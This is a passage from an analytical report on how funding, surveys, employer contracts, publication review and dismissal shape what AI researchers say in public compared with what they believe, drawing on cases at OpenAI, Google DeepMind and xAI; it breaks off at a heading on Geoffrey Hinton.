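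Researchers' behaviour depended less on why they had lost funding than on why they believed they had lost it. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and had begun to guard against optimistic forecasts. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, saleable programs, since experience had made researchers more careful about human-level AI but not about products.

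### Avoiding the name

Renaming research is an easy defence against a field's bad reputation. In McDermott's worst case, everyone "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Some people had already started. An audience member from a Fortune 50 company said his four-person group preferred "knowledge systems" to "expert systems" and was "trying to drop the term 'AI'", which he called "expectation management". People had often used "expert systems" itself as a less controversial name for AI.

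After the bust, more researchers avoided calling their work "artificial intelligence". John Markoff wrote in The New York Times in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Haigh reports that work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and that by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its peak.

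Fear explains only part of the move away from the name "AI". Haigh attributes the new names to a change in meaning: "AI" had come to mean symbolic AI, so it no longer described what neural-network researchers did. The count of phrases in books covers everyone who wrote about AI, and much of its fall may reflect lost interest. Still, Markoff's report and the businessman's remark both describe people dropping the name because of how it would sound. The fear also lasted, since many language researchers surveyed in 2022 still expected another winter.

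### From caution about progress to silence about danger

Almost all of these warnings concerned claims about what AI could do. On the 1984 panel, a journalist, Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine, raised the public's fears of surveillance, unemployment and loss of control. He thought these fears were as strong as the inflated hopes, and urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take a position as a community. The discussion that followed was mainly about funding, training and business.

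Researchers who feared for the field's credibility had a reason not to warn about very powerful machines, because such a warning implies that someone may soon build them. Muehlhauser examined a later search for published forecasts of human-level AI, which found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992. But the search was far from complete, and many researchers sincerely thought such machines were half a century away. Either that belief or the fear of losing a grant could explain why a researcher wrote nothing about them.

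## What researchers say in surveys compared with what they say in public

If the need for money, recruits or favorable laws distorts what AI researchers say in public, they should answer differently when they are anonymous. An ideal study would ask the same researchers the same question twice in one week, once on the record and once anonymously, and treat any difference as how much they adjust their answers for an audience.

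Studies that compare surveys with public statements mostly compare different people, who answered different questions, sometimes years apart. A gap can appear even when everyone is candid, because the researchers who choose to speak in public may hold unusual views. Finding no gap would not rule out an effect of incentives either, because anonymity removes the reward for saying something convenient but does not change the answer of a researcher who has sincerely come to believe it.

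### Public predictions and survey answers

The research group AI Impacts made the most direct comparison, which concerns timelines. It compared median dates for human-level AI from several surveys with predictions that similar groups of people had volunteered in public. The public predictions came from a dataset named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The survey dates were zero to two decades later than the public predictions, typically about one decade.

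*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, gives five reasons for such a gap. The first is that people tend to say what they think others don't already believe, so those with unusual timelines speak up most. This favours both very early and very late dates, but the other four reasons all favour early ones. For example, someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers are probably more interested in a book that predicts the earlier date.

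Record-keepers can also introduce bias. Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would have passed the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The dataset counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. Careful records cannot entirely solve this problem, because some people never state their predictions. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it after 2050 will probably not mention it. People who are optimistic about AI are also more likely to become AI researchers.

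Honest speakers with no grant, share price or law to consider would still produce a gap between surveys and public statements, so the gap cannot be read as the effect of incentives. AI Impacts estimates that publicity makes the median public prediction too early by less than a decade, so self-interest is unlikely to add a large further bias, at least on average. Opposite biases could still cancel out, for instance if company founders named early dates to please investors while professors named late ones to look cautious.

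The estimate is also weak, since AI Impacts calls the comparison rough and did not try to control for most variables. An earlier comparison by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also found later dates in surveys than in public predictions, but all their survey answers came from 1973 and most of their public predictions came from recent decades.

### Optimists in the field

Predictions differ more by who makes them than by whether they are made in a survey or in public. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* splits the same dataset by occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date for AGI, here meaning human-level AI, was 2033 for researchers working specifically on it and 2051 for other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups were about five years apart, but the least optimistic were at least sixty years apart.

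These medians are based on 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. It argues that expert predictions could be decades too early because optimists tend to enter AI, and especially AGI research. A survey would not remove this bias, because the optimists have already joined the field before anyone is surveyed.

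AI Impacts concedes that expertise could also explain the difference, since people who worked on AGI may have known something that other researchers did not. The group was describing opinion in 2015, before Anthropic existed. Progress since then makes the early dates that AGI researchers predicted look less like wishful thinking.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Pluralistic ignorance arises when members of a group misjudge what most of the group believes. A researcher who wrongly feels outnumbered may keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) tested for such errors in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey, conducted in May and June 2022, asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of the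 field they thought would agree.

Although 480 people completed this "metasurvey", its results cover only the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main publications. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who had done so. Nearly three-quarters of the 327 worked in academia, and 58% lived in the United States.

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
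| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Recent developments are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Funding and jobs will fall by at least half within ten years | 38% | 30% |
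| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Private firms have too much influence over the field | 61% | 77% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. They expected almost half their colleagues to think that scaling could solve practically any important problem, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect the field's views.

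The size of that error depends partly on the survey's method. Respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the average uses the midpoint of each band. People guessing at random would average 50%, so ignorance of colleagues' views could account for much of the 47%. Guessing would also make respondents look well informed about AGI, because opinion on it was divided almost evenly.

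But guessing cannot explain every mistake. Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but the average prediction was that only 38% would think so. Random guesses would have come closer. Researchers apparently did overestimate how far their colleagues had given up on linguistic theory in favour of bigger models.

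The people who promoted scaling may have been louder, better funded or more newsworthy than the doubters, and any of these could be true without anyone having misstated a belief. The 17% figure also doesn't show that believers in scaling were wrong, because the survey measured only opinion and took place before ChatGPT appeared. According to the published version, views may have changed since.

In 2022, more than a third of respondents thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and respondents predicted this share almost exactly. Some objected that the comparison with all-out nuclear war was too strong and said they would have agreed with milder wording. Concern about severe danger was therefore common.

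The researchers surveyed overestimated how many of their colleagues expected a collapse in funding. In the preprint of their study, Michael and colleagues report that 30% agreed one would come within ten years, including only 7% who agreed outright rather than weakly. 62% agreed that one would come within thirty years. The survey did not ask whether anyone had changed a public statement for fear of a collapse.

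Respondents also had a lower opinion of their field's research than they expected their colleagues to have. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less willing to speak in public, or that people hear them but assume they are a minority. They also warn that the answers reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A respondent may agree with a statement to take a side in a familiar argument, so even survey answers may be given with an audience in mind.

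### Two large surveys about danger

Surveys of AI researchers can differ more from one another than from researchers' public statements. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

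Small changes in wording had large effects on timelines. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 and the second group's in 2116, though the two events are almost the same.

In the question about tasks, some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success by certain fixed years. The median wait was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. This difference is larger than the decade that AI Impacts attributes to publicity, so it is hard to treat any single survey number as the researchers' true belief. Answers about danger also depend on the question. Fortune (2026) reports that in the group's 2022 survey, the typical respondent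 gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

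Dietterich has a point, since an estimate of what would happen if such machines existed is not a forecast that they will exist. But a conditional question can still be useful if readers remember the condition, and the headlines about a 5% chance of extinction did little to remind them of it. His other complaint, that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis, applies to nearly every opinion survey.

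Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought.

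To limit bias, Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues instead of the two they had used in 2022, and compared response rates across groups of researchers. Researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, and most groups responded at similar rates.

These checks make it less likely that one unusual part of the field dominated the results. But they work only for traits that can be observed in people who did not respond, and nobody had recorded how worried those people were. AI Impacts argues that surveys suffer little from this problem because people usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, but Dietterich decided after seeing them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the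 survey had attracted junior people and people eager to be heard.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only about 4% of those invited gave usable answers. The survey deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

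A further 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, which the analysis counts separately from existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call the results a corrective to the focus on long-term and speculative risks. The findings show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but they do not contradict the 2023 survey. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

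Researchers were also far more positive about AI than the British public. About 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Yet both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. These answers give no sign that researchers privately feared something very different from what the public had heard about.

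Both survey teams asked questions that suited their views about which dangers deserve attention. AI Impacts asked about extinction and found substantial concern, while O'Donovan and colleagues, who study the social side of technology, asked an open question and found mostly social worries. Someone comparing a lab leader's speech with what researchers think can therefore make the speech look extreme or ordinary by choosing which survey to cite.

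### Company researchers and academics

If employers' interests shape beliefs as well as public statements, company researchers should hold different views from academics even in private. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, a view their employers might want them to hold. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% of academics). Requiring AI companies to get explicit permission from the creators of text and images used as training data would go against the commercial interest of many of those companies, but 43% of industry researchers supported it, close to the 47% of academics who did.

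The metasurvey found a wider split on whether private firms had too much influence over the field. About 82% of academics thought so, and even among respondents in industry, a 58% majority agreed. The gap may reflect company staff defending their employers, or academics resenting rivals with more computing power.

"Industry" covers many companies that do not train frontier models, and frontier-lab employees are hard to reach. They made up only 9 of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked specialists to rank AI risks. Field, Douglas and Krueger reached a larger share for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including 7 then at frontier labs and 4 who had left one. They kept participants anonymous and let them review their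 quotations before publication.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than frontier-lab researchers about explosive growth, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating pace. Lab leaders publicly say they expect very rapid progress, and some researchers at the labs said similar things anonymously in the interviews. This is evidence against the idea that such expectations are just a story for investors.

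The interviews are weaker evidence about how common these beliefs are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and a training programme in AI safety. Hiring may also have selected for these views. One participant, a startup founder, said that labs have to raise another $20 billion a year and that the key to doing so is "managing investor expectations" and showing revenue growth.

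An anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, is more directly about freedom to speak, including the barriers to raising concerns. It is open to staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AIWI says it will publish a report. To protect respondents, it lets them leave out even their employer's name, which makes it harder to confirm that they work at a lab. It tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

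AI companies may not welcome surveys of their employees. AIWI said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees about internal whistleblowing channels.

Anonymity matters enough to some employees that they choose it when signing public statements. *Pacing the Frontier* is a public statement signed by employees of frontier AI companies. A copy of the signatory list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 entries. Of these, 267, or nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Some of these signatories may fear their employers, while others may just dislike publicity. A count of named supporters would miss them, and even the full list leaves out anyone who agreed but did not trust the promise of anonymity.

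### Comparing the same speaker

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's study of the European consultation came closer to the ideal design because it compared each organisation's survey answers with its written comments. The language model that scored the comments gave almost identical results across five runs. But its scores for concern about rights were only weakly correlated with the survey answers on rights (0.18), and almost as strongly correlated with the answers on explainable AI (0.16). The scores may have reflected a general tone of concern. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore warn that a model that scores consistently may still be measuring the wrong thing.

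Their method has two further limits. They standardised both sets of scores across the whole sample, which makes the average gap zero. Business associations' comments sounded more worried than their survey answers only relative to other respondents, so the gap does not show that they expressed more concern than they felt. If every organisation had exaggerated by the same amount, the method would not have detected it. The organisations also submitted both their survey answers and their comments to the European Commission, so one that wanted to impress the regulator had a reason to adjust both.

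Another approach is to study how people's language changes when their incentives suddenly change. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines economists' language after the US administration began scrutinising federally funded research for certain words in early 2025. Economists at universities that depended more on federal money reduced their use of the flagged words in sensitive contexts, such as gender, race and the environment. The reduction extended to research that did not acknowledge federal funding, and differences in the universities' financial distress did not explain it. Part of the decline came from papers mainly about these topics, so some economists apparently changed what they studied as well as how they described it.

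This design uses published papers as evidence, so it needs no confidential answers. Researchers could apply it to AI when a lab tightens its publication rules or a major funder changes its priorities. It would show whether people spoke differently afterwards, but not whether their earlier or later statements were closer to what they believed.

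## Contracts, publication review and dismissal: how employers limit speech

A company can limit what its researchers say in public by forbidding criticism in their contracts, reviewing papers before publication, and dismissing people who speak against its wishes. These controls leave documents behind, so there is better evidence for them than for most other pressures on researchers. But although a contract shows what a company tried to prevent, it seldom shows what researchers would have said without it.

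### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology companies routinely ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which protect information such as model designs and customers' data. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call a former employer reckless, as long as they reveal no secrets. A non-disparagement agreement protects the company's reputation by barring people who sign it from making such criticisms, even if all their evidence is already public.

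In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Piper's estimate that this was probably worth millions of dollars for each person. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer had told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

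Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Piper's second report, based on leaked documents, described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, leaving little time to consider them.

Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. But Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed some of the leaked documents. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023. This does not prove that he knew about the provision, since he may have signed without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration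 of lying to employees about the provision (Fortune, 2025).

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless the promise was mutual. In a mutual agreement the company also promises not to criticize the employee, often as part of settling a dispute. Some people who left on the worst terms may therefore still have been barred from criticizing OpenAI.

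The clause could have kept people quiet even if, as Altman said, nobody lost any equity, because OpenAI had no need to carry out the threat against people who obeyed it. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

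### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to stop using vested pay to punish it;
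- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request went furthest because it would sometimes excuse an employee for breaking confidentiality. The signatories argued they needed such promises because ordinary whistleblower law deals with illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee.

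Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discusses a New York Times report in which some signatories accused the company of using "hardball tactics" to keep people quiet. But people who ask for freedom to speak do not necessarily have a warning to give. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at DeepMind, said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer.

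### The DeepMind protest

OpenAI presented its terms to employees who were leaving. Google DeepMind put a similar clause in the employment contracts of staff in Britain, so these employees agreed to it before they knew what they might want to criticize.

The clause became a public issue after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that her colleagues then checked their own contracts. On 3 November The Washington Post described a contract it had seen that banned criticism indefinitely, even after employment ended. Two current employees, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that such terms made it harder to inform the public about the possible consequences of AI. One said that staff speaking out was often the only way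 people learned of harms, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the contracts.

Google said that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees, had removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires, and allowed staff to report concerns internally. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as adding that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". An executive also told UK staff that Google did not enforce the restriction against former employees, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

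Staff want Google to change the old contracts too. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the dispute, points out that promising not to use a clause is different from deleting it. Google's managers could change their minds, so a researcher deciding whether to speak has to consider the next decade as well as current policy. The assurance about former employees also doesn't cover current ones. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

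Still, the clause did not silence everyone. Liguori gave a long interview that appeared in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) the day after she resigned, about two weeks before Google's assurance became public. She told Breese that she had been prepared to lose her job, but that the prospect of Google suing her was "different". Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner had criticized the Pentagon deal on X under his own name months earlier, while still at DeepMind. Both were objecting to contracts that the press had already covered. Their cases show that some people will accept the risk of speaking, but not whether colleagues whose information is less public, or who have smaller savings, would do the same.

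### Review before publication

A company can also control which papers its researchers publish. At most large labs, researchers must submit a draft for internal approval before they send it to a conference or journal. Reviewers look for trade secrets, unpatented inventions and mistakes, and they may also look for anything that could embarrass the company.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. When researchers wrote a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, a senior manager told them to "take great care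 to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google products.

Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. According to Reuters, the draft explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but the authors removed the discussion of legal risk after company reviews. The paper therefore omitted a consequence of its finding that mattered to regulators.

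These drafts are unusually good evidence because outsiders can compare what the researchers meant to say with what was published. With an exit agreement, they have to guess what a silent person might have said. But the comparison doesn't show why the text changed. A company lawyer might remove a legal claim because it is damaging, or because computer scientists had got the law wrong.

The best-known dispute over publication review arose the same month. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it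 accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. These are ordinary academic complaints, but conferences have their own referees to deal with them, and the referees accepted the paper. It appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and the dispute brought it far more readers than such a paper would normally get.

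Competition later gave labs a second reason to hold papers back. In April 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on seven current and former DeepMind researchers, reported that the lab had made it harder to get papers approved and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine Google releasing work like its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, now. A current employee said DeepMind had blocked research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially GPT-4. But the same employee said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT too, because publishing it would have looked like a hostile act. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

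A lab's publication review can distort the public picture of AI in both directions. An embargo on methods keeps the best techniques private for longer, which leads outsiders to underestimate progress. But they overestimate the lab's own model when the lab blocks an unfavourable comparison.

A company can also influence what its researchers study, before there is a draft to review. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI that September, told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research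 on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI said the team's analysis was rigorous and the team's scope had grown.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, which has no duty to study every harm. It becomes a problem when legislators treat the resulting papers as a fair sample of what the company's economists found, because even a reader who checks the methods of a published study can't check for studies that nobody finished.

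### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, gave a statement about technical progress financial consequences. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable product by declaring that it had.

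In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a second test, "sufficient AGI", which depended on a system's ability to generate a set level of profit and required Microsoft's agreement. The Information later reported that the figure was about $100 billion. This test differed from the one based on abilities in OpenAI's charter, so OpenAI's leaders had at least two contractual meanings of AGI to keep in mind when they used the term in public.

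In June 2025 WIRED described an unpublished OpenAI paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, that sorted AI systems into stages. If the published scale had placed OpenAI's models at a low level and the board had declared AGI soon afterwards, Microsoft could have used the paper to dispute the declaration. Some of WIRED's sources said the Microsoft contract was one reason OpenAI didn't publish it. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect the partnership, and another source said it had fallen short of the company's technical standards. Both reasons could be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

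Later agreements removed most of the clause's effect. Under a deal announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed it. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel agreed. In April 2026 the companies dropped that condition too, so the payments now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's progress, up to a fixed total. OpenAI's leaders still have investors and recruits to consider when they talk about AGI, but they have much less to gain from Microsoft by declaring that they have reached it.

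### Dismissal

Employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid, usually including an unwelcome social media post. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code, placing Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below some of OpenAI's models. By his account, xAI said the post confirmed that Grok 3 existed and told him to delete it or lose his job. De Kraker objected that Musk had already discussed the model in public, and resigned.

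The ranking was a mild opinion about a commercial product. If De Kraker's account is right, colleagues would have learned that even a modest comparison with a rival could lose them their jobs at xAI. But this is only his side of the story, and companies have good reason to stop staff from discussing unreleased products.

Other dismissals are just as hard to interpret, because the employer usually gives a reason unrelated to opinions. In February 2021, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, and said she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it called a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comments, and that he had previously angered managers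 by sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Colleagues may become more cautious whether a broken rule is the real reason for a dismissal or a pretext.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws limit an employer's power to punish people for reporting wrongdoing, and usually override contracts that forbid such reports. These laws differ in whom they protect, what those people can report and to whom.

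| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose work is to assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former workers | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company and regulators; the public in limited cases |
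| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including after they leave | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage and cover-ups | The employer and regulators; the press under stricter conditions |
| The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security | The employer, federal regulators and Congress |

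Some laws protect employees only when they report an illegal act. California's act also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no rule, but the danger must be a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection does not cover engineers outside the safety team or anyone who goes to a newspaper.

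The EU's directive protects people who go public only in certain cases, such as when they have already reported the breach and nobody acted in time, or when the danger to the public is imminent. British law sets similar conditions. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that British law does not automatically protect all criticism in the public interest, so DeepMind's staff cannot be sure what they may say.

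American securities law adds some protection by forbidding companies to obstruct reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the commission that the company's agreements discouraged such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make them.

These laws mostly protect reports of wrongdoing, so they do little for a researcher who thinks that the company is exaggerating its progress, that its timelines are too long, or that its model is worse than a rival's. The public debate about AI depends heavily on such opinions and forecasts from insiders. Neither Cunningham's complaint about advocacy nor De Kraker's ranking included an allegation of a crime or specific danger. Liguori's case is harder to classify because she accused Google of complicity in grave crimes as well as bad judgement.

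In a lecture in November 2026, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive whose memoir Meta disputes, urged the British government to ban non-disclosure agreements outright and retrospectively so that AI insiders could raise the alarm. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the government's plan would free victims of crime and workplace harassment to speak. That plan would not help a researcher whose only concern is that a lab is moving too fast.

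### Reasons for secrecy, and what silence means

A complete ban on secrecy would do harm. Labs spend billions of dollars on methods that a rival could copy from a single well-written paper. Publishing ways to bypass a model's safeguards, or to use it to attack computer networks, can help criminals if the problem hasn't been fixed. Users expect their conversations to stay private. Google similarly cites the "sensitive nature of our work" as a reason for the noncompete agreements that keep some DeepMind staff from joining rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

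These are good reasons for confidentiality agreements and for reviewing papers that could reveal dangerous information, but not for a lifelong ban on criticism, because an employee can say that a company is careless without revealing how its models work. The right-to-warn signatories made a similar distinction when they accepted the protection of trade secrets.

A ban on criticism also makes praise less informative. Suppose ten people leave a lab, six who think well of its safety work and four who think badly of it. If a contract keeps the four critics quiet, the public hears six favourable opinions and no unfavourable ones. Listeners who know about the contract can give the praise less weight. But OpenAI's agreement barred former employees from revealing that it existed, so until May 2024 most listeners had no reason to discount the praise.

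No one knows how many such critics there were. A former employee may say nothing because of a contract, or because they are content, busy, loyal to friends or looking for another job in the industry. Showing that an agreement kept someone quiet would require evidence that they knew of a problem, wanted to speak and held back because of the agreement. Comparing what former OpenAI staff said before and after the company released them from their agreements would be a partial test, but press attention in those weeks also gave people who had never felt silenced a new reason to speak.

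## Researchers' own accounts of holding back or shading their views

If employers keep researchers from saying what they think, we would expect researchers to say something different after they leave. Comparing what the same person says before and after leaving is a natural experiment, but a rough one, because the employer's pressure is not the only thing that changes. New evidence may have both changed the researcher's mind and prompted the resignation. Journalists who ignored an employee start calling, and someone who has given up a good job has to explain why. Many people who leave also have a new employer or a cause to promote.

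### Geoffrey Hinton

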